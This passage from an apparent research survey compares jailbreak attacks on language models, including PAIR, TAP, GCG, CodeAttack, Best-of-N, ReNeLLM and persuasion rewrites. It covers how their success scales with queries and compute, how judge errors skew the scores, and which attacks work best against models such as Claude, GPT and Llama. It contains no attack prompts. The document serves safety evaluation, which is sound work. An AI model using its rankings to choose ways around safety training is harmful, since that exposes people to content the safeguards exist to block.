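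Scrambling also shows why the spread matters for rankings. On GPT-4.1-mini, it started out behind ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write suffixes, but had overtaken it by the 15th try. By the 1,000th try, scrambling's success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

SABER's assumptions limit where it applies. It assumes that tries are independent, so PAIR's successive prompts can't count as separate tries, since each builds on earlier failures, but a whole PAIR run could count as one. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations, and the remaining errors were mostly underestimates. The distribution also implies that every request can be broken with enough tries. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which some share of requests is unbreakable, so the ASR levels off below 100%. But it is hard to distinguish unbreakable requests from very hard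 ones in a small test.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. They sampled responses to plain requests and to requests with text from GCG or AutoDAN added. (They call the added text a prompt injection, although here the user adds it.) For plain requests, the share still holding out fell polynomially, in proportion to $B^{-\nu}$, which is SABER's formula with $\nu$ in place of $\alpha$. With the added text, weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed

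$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}B \approx C\,B^{-\nu}e^{-\mu B}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the last factor makes the decline exponential. The difference is enormous at large budgets. With $\nu = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0$, going from 100 to 1,000 tries reduces the share holding out to about a third of what it was. With $\mu = 0.01$, it falls to less than a twenty-thousandth.

Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to the requests least likely to succeed. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, they keep failing for a very long time and $\mu$ is zero. If the attack gives every request at least a 1% chance per try, the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks by at least 1% with each try, which is exponential decline. For a stronger OpenAI model, the decline stayed polynomial even under attack.

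*Escaping Alignment* disputes both kinds of curve. Its tests mostly added random noise to the model's internal encoding of a prompt. The exponent was not constant but rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. An exponential decline did appear, but the paper attributes it to the size of the test set. Once the budget is large enough to break even the hardest of 400 requests, that request determines the rest of the curve, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with more tries. The switch to exponential decline came later in larger random subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts.

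The paper did not repeat the GCG experiments, so it doesn't directly refute Halder and colleagues. Its explanation could still cover their result, because a stronger attack breaks the hardest request sooner and so would make the switch happen earlier in any finite test set. When the paper fitted SABER's Beta distribution to at most 100 tries and extrapolated as far as 10,000, the predicted share of requests still unbroken was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and almost 2 on another. The paper's own five-parameter model was wrong by a factor of about 1.2. SABER has predicted well at 1,000 tries, but extrapolating a hundredfold is less safe than extrapolating tenfold.

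### When the judge is wrong

All of these calculations take the judge's verdicts as correct. Let $s$ be the true one-shot success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, it accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, so the measured ASR is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Knowing that a judge is 80% accurate therefore isn't enough to correct its results. Researchers need $t$ and $f$ separately for each model and each attack, which means checking a sample of responses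 by hand.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which of two Claude models looked safer depended on the judge. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on a GPT model, it succeeded on 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. Suppose a target never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its responses, independently each time. An attack with one response per request would score 1%, while an attack with 100 responses per request would score about 63%. A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of attacks that make many tries, such as repeated sampling, more than the score of a template used once.

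Far more than 1% of the responses a judge flags as harmful can be false alarms. *Escaping Alignment* ran two widely used judge models on the same responses from a small Qwen model. One flagged 4.4% of them as harmful and the other 0.3%. A person who reviewed a sample without seeing the verdicts found that 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second.

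### Responses that comply but don't help

Some judges count useless responses as successes. A keyword judge, for example, counts any response without a stock refusal phrase. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared such a judge with a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each response was. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, ranked first of eight attacks under the keyword judge, with a mean ASR of 96.0% over three target models, but last under the stricter judge, with 2.7%. In a review of 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

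A fixed correction for lenient judging wouldn't solve this, because which judge is more lenient depends on the attack. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave translation a 62.7% success rate but gave DeepInception zero, while the stricter judge gave DeepInception 37.3%. Attacks that rephrase a request persuasively ranked first under the stricter judge, with 52.7%, but scored only 6.7% under the classifier. Without reliable human labels for these responses, we can't tell from the paper which judge is right about DeepInception.

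A high success rate is also weak evidence about a model's safety if most of the requests are borderline or harmless. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the category of political activities, at over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly have violated it in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were harmless, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it.

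### How much depends on an attack's settings

Even with the same requests, judge and target, an attack's success rate can vary widely with its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks on Mistral-7B with 100 requests. They tried nine settings of PAIR, combining three sets of instructions for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of revision. They also tried 36 settings of bijection learning, which uses examples to teach the target a made-up letter code and then makes the request in that code.

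| Attack on Mistral-7B | Settings | Best | Mean | Broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

Bijection learning wins when each attack uses its best setting, but PAIR wins on average success rate. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three figures. They agree that the best setting matters, since a capable attacker would use it, but argue that its result alone doesn't show how typical that result is or how many requests other settings would break.

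The mean is also flawed, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Six of the 36 bijection settings leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they don't encode the request, and the 81% comes from one of these. The 30 settings that do change letters have a mean of 6% and a best result of 28%. The 81% is therefore almost no evidence of whether codes work. PAIR's mean is low partly because it includes runs with only one or two rounds. With three rounds, its three sets of instructions scored 53%, 55% and 69%.

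The last column is another best-of-many count. Running all three versions of PAIR for three rounds takes up to nine target calls per request, compared with three for the best version alone, so some of the rise from 69% to 88% may come from the extra tries. The best setting, at 81%, takes one target call per use, but Maple and colleagues generated 3,600 responses to find it. If an attacker had to repeat that search, it would count toward the attack's fixed cost.

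## Which attacks win when each gets the same number of queries?

He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 target calls per request. Two of the three sets of handwritten templates beat every automated attack except one, although they used at most eight calls. But most of that evidence comes from older models. On newer ones, the automated attacks that use an attacker model did better.

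### Eleven attacks on five targets

The main experiment used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. The targets were GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two sizes of gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI. The seven LLM-driven attacks all used the same small attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so none had the advantage of a stronger one. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses. Every attack had to work from the target's outputs alone, which ruled out GCG.

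Each attack stopped at the first response the judge accepted. If the judge accepted none, the request counted as 100 calls, except for the template attacks, which ran out of texts after at most eight.

The table shows averages over the five targets. The last column gives the number of calls per success, including calls made in failed attempts. For templates, this number is an upper limit.

| Attack | Type | ASR | Average target calls | Calls per success |
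|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | LLM-driven, with handwritten scenarios | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4 |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 90.7% | at most 8 | at most 9 |
| CipherChat | 5 templates | 88.5% | at most 5 | at most 6 |
| Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| TAP | LLM-driven | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
| Rainbow Teaming | LLM-driven | 65.9% | 48.8 | 74 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | LLM-driven | 61.7% | 51.2 | 83 |
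| PAIR | LLM-driven | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79 |
| GPTFuzzer | LLM-driven | 43.7% | 62.4 | 143 |
| AutoDAN | LLM-driven | 27.7% | 80.4 | 290 |
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 24.1% | at most 8 | at most 33 |

CodeAttack, a handwritten attack that presents the request as a programming task, succeeded more often in eight calls than TAP did in 100. But DeepInception, which is also handwritten and wraps the request in layers of fiction, came last. It succeeded on 56.5% of requests to the smaller Llama model, 3.5% of those to the larger one and none of those to gpt-oss-120b.

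Two of the low scores for automated attacks may be misleading. AutoDAN was designed for attackers who can see the target's probabilities, but attackers in this test can't. Rainbow Teaming, which builds up a varied collection of prompts and reuses what worked, scored 0% on gpt-oss-120b but 47% on the same model with a different set of requests. Without gpt-oss-120b, Rainbow Teaming's average would rise to 82%.

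Best-of-N's lead over TAP also depends on the target. It comes from the two gpt-oss models, where Best-of-N won by 92.0% to 58.0% and by 71.0% to 22.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP won by 85.0% to 54.5%. Best-of-N may have been at a disadvantage on every target, because the study turned off the targets' randomness, so only changes to the prompt could vary the responses.

### How the budget changes the ranking

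On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the 200 requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The first gap is 34 requests and the second is nine, so the evidence is much stronger for TAP's early lead than for Best-of-N's later one. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of the requests with one call, slightly more than TAP did with five.

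The same crossover appears in the averages over all five targets when He and colleagues used JailbreakBench, another public set, with 100 requests:

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
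| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR ranked behind Best-of-N at one call, ahead at five and behind again at ten. CodeAttack reached 91.2% on these requests with its eight templates, well above TAP, Best-of-N and PAIR with 100 calls.

To check how much the results depend on the choice of requests, He and colleagues randomly resampled the HarmBench requests 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their overall shapes, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at particular budgets. This check doesn't cover variation between runs. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, yet it averaged 81.3% in the main results and 78.4% in the set reported for a second attacker model, so gaps of a few points mean little.

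### The extra calls behind ReNeLLM's win

ReNeLLM needed very few target calls partly because its attacker model can rewrite a request up to ten times before the target sees it. To reach 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, it needed a budget of four target calls but made 30 attacker calls on average. Rainbow Teaming needed 82 target calls and 20 attacker calls.

TAP used more calls of both kinds, 89 to the target and 59 to the attacker. The overhead also varies with the setup. ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and fewer than four attacker calls in a test that used a different attacker model, target and set of requests.

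Fang and colleagues counted tokens, which measure this extra work better than the number of calls to the target model does. In their tests of 30 attacks, PAIR had a high success rate but used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM, whose success rate was competitive. Each attack ran with the settings from its original paper, so the comparison didn't hold token use equal, but it suggests that ReNeLLM doesn't use many tokens for an LLM-driven attack, even with its rewriting.

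But ReNeLLM's win is weak evidence for optimization. Fang and colleagues classify it as random sampling because it generates new versions of a request without learning from the target's responses to earlier ones. It also relies on handwritten scenarios. The attacks that do revise their prompts based on the target's responses, such as PAIR and TAP, did much worse in the main comparison.

The token counts also give a rough measure of the computation needed to adopt a published attack. On a sample of 12 attacks, the AI agents that turned papers into working code used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack, of which 3.24 million came from a cache. The simpler attacks, which build a single prompt, averaged 4.41 million tokens, compared with 3.98 million for those that revise prompts using the target's responses. With only three attacks of each kind, the difference could easily be chance.

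### Newer targets and a second judge

He and colleagues also ran four of the attacks against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. This time they set the limit at 20 calls, took the requests from JailbreakBench, and used GPT-4o as the judge, counting only its highest score as a success.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
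|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35.3% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35.0% |
| CodeAttack (8 calls) | 33% | 11% | 11% | 18.3% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% |

TAP succeeded about twice as often as CodeAttack here, and five times as often as Best-of-N. Much of its lead over CodeAttack came from making more calls. CodeAttack ran out of templates after eight calls, with a success rate of 18.3%, while TAP could continue. TAP averaged 12.7% after five calls and 20.3% after ten, so the two were probably about level after eight.

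TAP also elicited responses that were more useful to an attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, TAP averaged 0.43 over all requests, ReNeLLM 0.33, Best-of-N 0.12 and CodeAttack 0.10. TAP and ReNeLLM had the same success rate, so that measure alone doesn't show the difference between them.

The change of judge could have produced some of these differences, but both judges assessed attacks on the two gpt-oss models with the same requests, so their results can be compared. CodeAttack's results fell only slightly under GPT-4o, from 89% to 86% on the smaller model and from 82% to 76% on the larger. TAP scored 60% and 31% under GPT-4o with 20 calls, compared with 56% and 31% under Llama Guard with 100. Since TAP did at least as well with a fifth of the calls, Llama Guard probably undercounted its successes. CodeAttack still won clearly on both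 models under GPT-4o, so the judge doesn't explain its lead there. CipherChat's 88.5% rests on Llama Guard alone.

### Are the templates unusually good ones?

CodeAttack and CipherChat were already known to work when He and colleagues chose them, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a newly written template would do. Published search methods were also selected because they worked, but a search, unlike a fixed template, can adjust its prompts to an unfamiliar target.

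Hindsight still doesn't fully explain CodeAttack's success. It dates from 2024 and gpt-oss from 2025, so nobody could have tuned CodeAttack's templates against those models. An attacker could have reused the templates on gpt-oss without writing anything new.

Similar templates failed on the same model. Fang and colleagues tested three attacks that put requests into formal structures such as code, equations or database queries. These averaged 66.0% over ten targets but only 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b, where CodeAttack scored between 76% and 83.5% in the other study. CodeAttack wasn't among their 30 attacks, and the two studies used different requests and settings. Even so, an attacker can't assume a template will work just because it resembles a successful one. Trying several takes only a few target calls, which is the main advantage of having a set of eight.

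Their results for search don't give a stable ranking either. Attacks that revise prompts using the target's responses had the highest average of four families, at 60.3%. They beat sampling attacks 71.5% to 45.0% on GPT-4 but lost 26.8% to 50.9% on GPT-5.1. The loss on GPT-5.1 was due to two variants of one sampling attack, which scored 94% and 90%. The other three sampling attacks averaged about 23.5%, slightly below the attacks that use feedback.

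TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1 in these tests but 50% on GPT-5 in the tests by He and colleagues. The two models may differ in robustness, but the tests also used different requests and attack settings. One study's result for a recent model is therefore a poor guide to how well TAP will do on the next model.

### Would a stronger attacker model change the ranking?

Replacing Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model with a Mistral model of about the same size raised AutoDAN's average on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%, but changed the other LLM-driven attacks' averages by at most 5.1 percentage points. Both models are small, so these results show little about how a much more capable attacker model would perform.

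Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used PAIR, TAP and two other LLM-driven attacks, with about 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. They first removed the attacker models' safety training, because models with it often refuse to write attacks. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

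More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each target, the researchers fitted the curve

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)] + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target. The slope $k$ describes how much an increase in the attacker's capability helps, and $b$ describes how easy the target is to break when the two are equally capable.

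For the target Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.41, the fitted values are $k = 1.45$ and $b = -0.43$. The formula predicts that the best of the four attacks would succeed on 47% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B (score 0.46) as the attacker and 69% with Qwen2.5-72B (score 0.62).

A gain of that size could change the ranking in the main comparison. At the typical slope of 1.73, moving from the 7B to the 72B attacker triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If TAP's odds tripled on each of the five targets, its average success rate would rise from 70.3% to about 84%, slightly above Best-of-N (81.3%) but still below CodeAttack (90.7%). An attacker scoring 0.85 would raise TAP to about 97%, above CodeAttack, but that score is far higher than any attacker in the study achieved.

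These projections are rough because they apply a curve fitted to about 25 attempts to results from 100 attempts, and to targets outside the original fits. The curve also doesn't account for differences in safety training. For example, three Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B were much harder to break than their test scores suggested. But the direction is probably right, so the main comparison likely understates what LLM-driven attacks can do with the same number of target calls. Counting only target calls also leaves out the attacker's own computation, which is roughly ten times higher per token for the larger attacker.

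A better judge inside the attack helped much less. Panfilov and colleagues kept PAIR's attacker model fixed and changed the model that scores its attempts. A more capable judge was better at picking the best prompt, but the share of requests broken within 25 attempts stayed nearly the same.

The researchers also predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. Their forecast treats a person as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, but no people took part in the experiments. People can reuse a trick they discover on one request, as the researchers acknowledge, whereas the attacks tested start afresh each time. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about the future of handwritten attacks.

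### What search adds to a handwritten start

The comparisons so far are between whole attacks, so they mix the effect of searching with the effect of the starting text. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the same handwritten templates before and after a search. They used random search on a suffix, but instead of reading the target's probabilities, they asked the target which of two versions was more likely to get the desired response. These questions are also calls to the target, and the limit was 200 queries per request.

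They tested 50 harmful requests, with templates from Andriushchenko and colleagues as the starting point:

| Target | Before search | After search | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

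The search helped a lot with few queries, except on Claude Sonnet 4. The 2024 search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, used alone with up to 10,000 iterations, succeeded only about half the time on Llama-2-Chat-7B. The two searches were tested on different models, so their results don't show how much search methods improved in between.

Some of the gain may come from trying more often rather than from searching. A proper control would add random suffixes to the template, up to the same number of queries, without asking the target which suffix was better. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a control. If every try on GPT-4.1 mini had a 28% chance of success, random retrying would need 3.6 tries on average, close to the 4.9 queries that the search used.

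Retrying is a less convincing explanation for Llama-3.1-70B, where the template failed on all 50 requests. If each try had a 3% chance of success, 50 failures in a row would happen about 22% of the time, and 200 tries would almost always include a success. But the first success would take 33 tries on average, and the search needed only 15 queries. The target's answers probably guided the search, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

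On 56 test cases, the same method also raised the success rate of handwritten prompt injections by 27 to 55 percentage points on five models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the jailbreak search on two of the models from a random suffix, without a handwritten template. On Llama-3.1-70B, it still succeeded on every request and needed 16.6 queries, compared with 15.2 with the template, so the template hardly helped. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search succeeded on 78% of requests without the template and took 27.9 queries on average. With the template, it succeeded on 100% and took 12.5 queries, although the template alone had never worked on that model.

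## Which attacks win when each gets the same amount of computation?

Handwritten templates also do well when researchers count computation instead of target calls. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a set of eight templates succeeded on half of the test requests with less computation than PAIR or GCG on every model where they compared all three. But they ran GCG for only a small fraction of its usual length. In other tests, on a model with extra safety training, a long gradient search succeeded far more often than handwritten text.

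### Templates, PAIR and GCG on nine models

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran PAIR, GCG and a template attack called JailBroken against nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested a tenth model only with suffixes that GCG had found on another model. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. Each attack sends one prompt per step and stops at the first response the judge accepts, or after ten steps. JailBroken picks one of eight handwritten templates at random at each step.

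They summarize each attack with a risk-compute curve. For a limit of $\lambda$ steps, let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of requests broken within the limit, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average compute per request, counting only the steps that the attack ran. Plotting $\hat{R}$ against $\bar{C}$ gives the curve, and the compute to 50% risk is

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

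These are the results on HarmBench. "Never" means that the attack did not break half of the requests within ten steps.

| Target | TFLOPs to 50%: GCG | PAIR | Templates | Success after ten steps: GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu3-8B, after supervised training | Never | Never | 52.4 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu3-8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
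| Tulu3-8B, final model | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Never | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

On the final Tulu3 model, GCG used about 20 times as much compute as the templates to reach 50%, and PAIR used almost three times as much. The templates also needed the least compute on all nine models with the JailbreakBench requests, though some requests appear in both sets.

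PAIR ended with a higher success rate than the templates on three models, most clearly on Qwen3-4B, where it reached 98% and the templates 86%. Both methods were given ten steps, but a PAIR step takes more computation, so an attacker using templates could have made more tries for the same computation.

PAIR's successes are also less certain. The judge receives the rewritten prompt and the response, but not the original request, so it can't detect when the attacker model has drifted from the goal. In an example PAIR run printed by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the original request was for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the attacker model's prompt was about how to share open-source software. The target gave a harmless answer, and the judge counted it as a success.

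GCG's results depend heavily on the target model's training. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training against attacks written in ordinary language. After this training, templates and PAIR needed more compute, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training didn't cover anything like GCG's odd strings of tokens. Even so, GCG needed almost eight times as much compute as the templates on this model.

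### Why some totals are smaller than a single step

Some of these totals are lower than the printed formula would give. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the judge reads 1,800 to 2,200 tokens on average. If the judge has 8 billion parameters, reading those tokens alone takes about 32 TFLOPs per step, yet the templates reached 50% on the final Tulu3 model with a total of 25.7 TFLOPs.

The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the likeliest explanation is that the printed lengths are characters rather than tokens. The code cuts each prompt to 1,000 characters and each response to 1,500 before the judge reads them. Together with the judge's instructions, that comes to less than 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so an average of 2,000 tokens is impossible. If the lengths are characters, at about four per token, the formula gives the following for one step against an 8-billion-parameter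 target:

- Templates: 1 TFLOP for the response and 8 for the judge, or 9 in total. The reported figure for the base model, which gave in almost at once, is 9.2.
- GCG: 52.4 TFLOPs for the candidates and gradient, plus the same 9, or 61.4 in total. The reported figure for the base model is 59.3.

Both match closely. The figures in the earlier worked example, which treated the printed lengths as tokens, would shrink to about a quarter, but the ratios between attacks would stay the same. GCG probably uses more computation than reported, because its starting suffix of 20 exclamation marks would count as five tokens instead of 20.

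The judge also has a large effect on the comparison. It accounts for 8 of the 9 TFLOPs in a template step, and the attacker can do without it. Removing it lowers the estimated compute needed to reach 50% on the final Tulu3 model from 25.7 to about 3 TFLOPs for templates, but only from 503.6 to about 440 for GCG. GCG then needs about 150 times as much compute as templates, up from 20 times with the judge.

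Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist GCG much better but templates only slightly better. Moving from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B multiplied the compute needed to reach 50% by 20 for GCG but by only 2.8 for templates. Most of this difference comes from the judge, whose compute does not increase with the size of the target. The last two columns below are estimates based on character counts.

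| Attack | Reported TFLOPs, 0.5B to 7B | Average steps per request | TFLOPs without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 8.2 to 22.8 (2.8 times) | 1.0 to 2.6 | 0.06 to 2.2 (about 35 times) |
| GCG | 20.0 to 399.7 (20 times) | 1.8 to 7.3 | 6 to 340 (about 58 times) |

Excluding the judge's compute, templates need about 35 times as much compute on the larger model, and GCG about 58 times as much. Much of both increases comes from the model's size, since 14 times as many parameters require 14 times as much compute per token. The number of steps is a better measure of resistance, and it rose by a factor of 2.5 for templates and about 4 for GCG. The larger model does resist GCG more, but the difference is much smaller than the figures of 20 and 2.8 suggest.

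### Did GCG get a fair test?

Ten steps with 128 candidates each come to 1,280 candidate evaluations, about 0.5% of the 256,000 in the original GCG attack. A longer run would probably have raised GCG's final success rates, including on the two models where it never reached 50%. On the other seven, only a more efficient search could have reduced the compute GCG needed to reach 50%, because a longer run just adds steps after that point.

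The templates also had an advantage, since the count leaves out the work of writing them. Part of their success also comes from trying the same template more than once. In one printed run, the same template failed at step 2 and worked at step 10.

*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) tested three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 requests and 500 iterations per request. AttnGCG, a variant of the gradient-based attack GCG, succeeded on one request in just under six and a half hours. GPTFuzzer, which started from 25 handwritten templates, succeeded on 15 in a little over three hours. PAPILLON, which works similarly but starts without templates, succeeded on four.

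Giving each attack the same number of iterations did not equalize compute or the number of responses each attack got. AttnGCG got one response per request, from its final suffix, while GPTFuzzer got up to 500. The gap between GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON is more informative, because both could collect hundreds of responses per request. Martignago and colleagues attribute GPTFuzzer's lead largely to its handwritten starting templates, but they didn't test those templates on their own. The sample of 18 requests is also too small to measure the gap precisely.

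### How success grows with more compute

A comparison at one budget can hide a different ranking at another. *Scaling Trends* (2024) found that attack success rises smoothly with the compute an attacker spends, and that making a model larger doesn't reliably make it more robust. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on a common FLOPs scale: optimization-based attacks, prompts that a language model refines, repeated sampling, and genetic search. They fitted the results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. A simple version is

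$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/c_0}\right)$$

where $S(C)$ is the success score after spending compute $C$, $S_{\max}$ is the level that the attack approaches, and $c_0$ sets how quickly it gets there. An efficient attack has a small $c_0$, but a less efficient one may still win in the end if its ceiling is higher.

Suppose one attack has a ceiling of 80% and a $c_0$ of 10 TFLOPs, while another has a ceiling of 95% and a $c_0$ of 100 TFLOPs. With 50 TFLOPs, the first succeeds 79% of the time and the second 37%. Their success rates are equal at about 184 TFLOPs, and with 300 TFLOPs the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 90%. Anyone who reports only the compute needed to reach 50% success would pick the first attack and miss that the second does better with more compute.

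Wang and colleagues found that prompting-based attacks tend to be the most compute-efficient. To explain this, they treated each rewritten prompt as an optimization step, like a token swap in a gradient-based search such as GCG. When they compared the two kinds of update from the same starting state, the prompt-based updates made better progress, probably because a language model can change the whole framing of a request in one step, while GCG changes one token. Prompt-based attacks also had high success rates and produced text that looked less suspicious.

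The study shows that optimized attacks differ greatly in efficiency, so one can infer little about how much computation PAIR or TAP needs from the large amount GCG needs. The result is not evidence that handwritten attacks beat optimized ones, because none of the four kinds of attack is a fixed handwritten template.

More than half of TAP's successes against Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did not depend on feedback from the target. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which each attack first succeeded. For TAP, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 came at the first step, before the attacker model had seen a response. By the third step, further successes were much rarer. The strongest attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively, never revises it, and used the least computation of any attack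 in the study.

### Sampling more and optimizing less

The standard way of running GCG wastes most of its compute, according to Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Generating the single response at the end of a run takes less than 0.01% of the run's compute. On Llama-3.1-8B, one GCG step takes about 330 TFLOPs, and generating a 256-token response takes 3.8. Skipping one step would free enough compute to generate more than 80 additional responses.

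To find a better balance, they ran five existing attacks on 100 HarmBench requests and saved the prompt from every step. They then sampled many responses to each saved prompt, so they could calculate what any mix of steps and responses would have achieved. Their targets included two ordinary models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two hardened against attack. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The other was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to go back to refusing even after it has begun to comply.

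Sampling more responses and running fewer steps reduced the compute needed for a given success rate by up to a factor of 100, and raised the success rate at equal compute by up to 37 percentage points. The best plans that matched the standard attacks took 100 to 200 responses per request. Taking all of those responses from the final prompt worked about as well as taking them from prompts throughout the run.

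The next table compares their GCG results with their results for plain requests with no attack. The compute figures are calculated from their per-step and per-response figures for Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns give success rates.

| Plan for each request | Approximate TFLOPs | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, 1,000 responses | 3,800 | 61% | 9% | 9% |
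| GCG, 5 steps, 50 responses | 1,800 | 46% | 7% | 4% |
| GCG, 250 steps, 1 response | 82,500 | 37% | 2% | 4% |
| GCG, 250 steps, 50 responses | 82,700 | 79% | 11% | 52% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps of GCG with 50 responses beat 250 steps with one response, using about 1/45 of the compute. Repeating the plain request also beat the standard GCG attack by a wide margin. But when Beyer and colleagues replaced GCG's usual objective with one designed for repeated sampling, five steps with 50 responses succeeded 64% of the time, slightly better than 1,000 responses to the plain request and with about half the compute.

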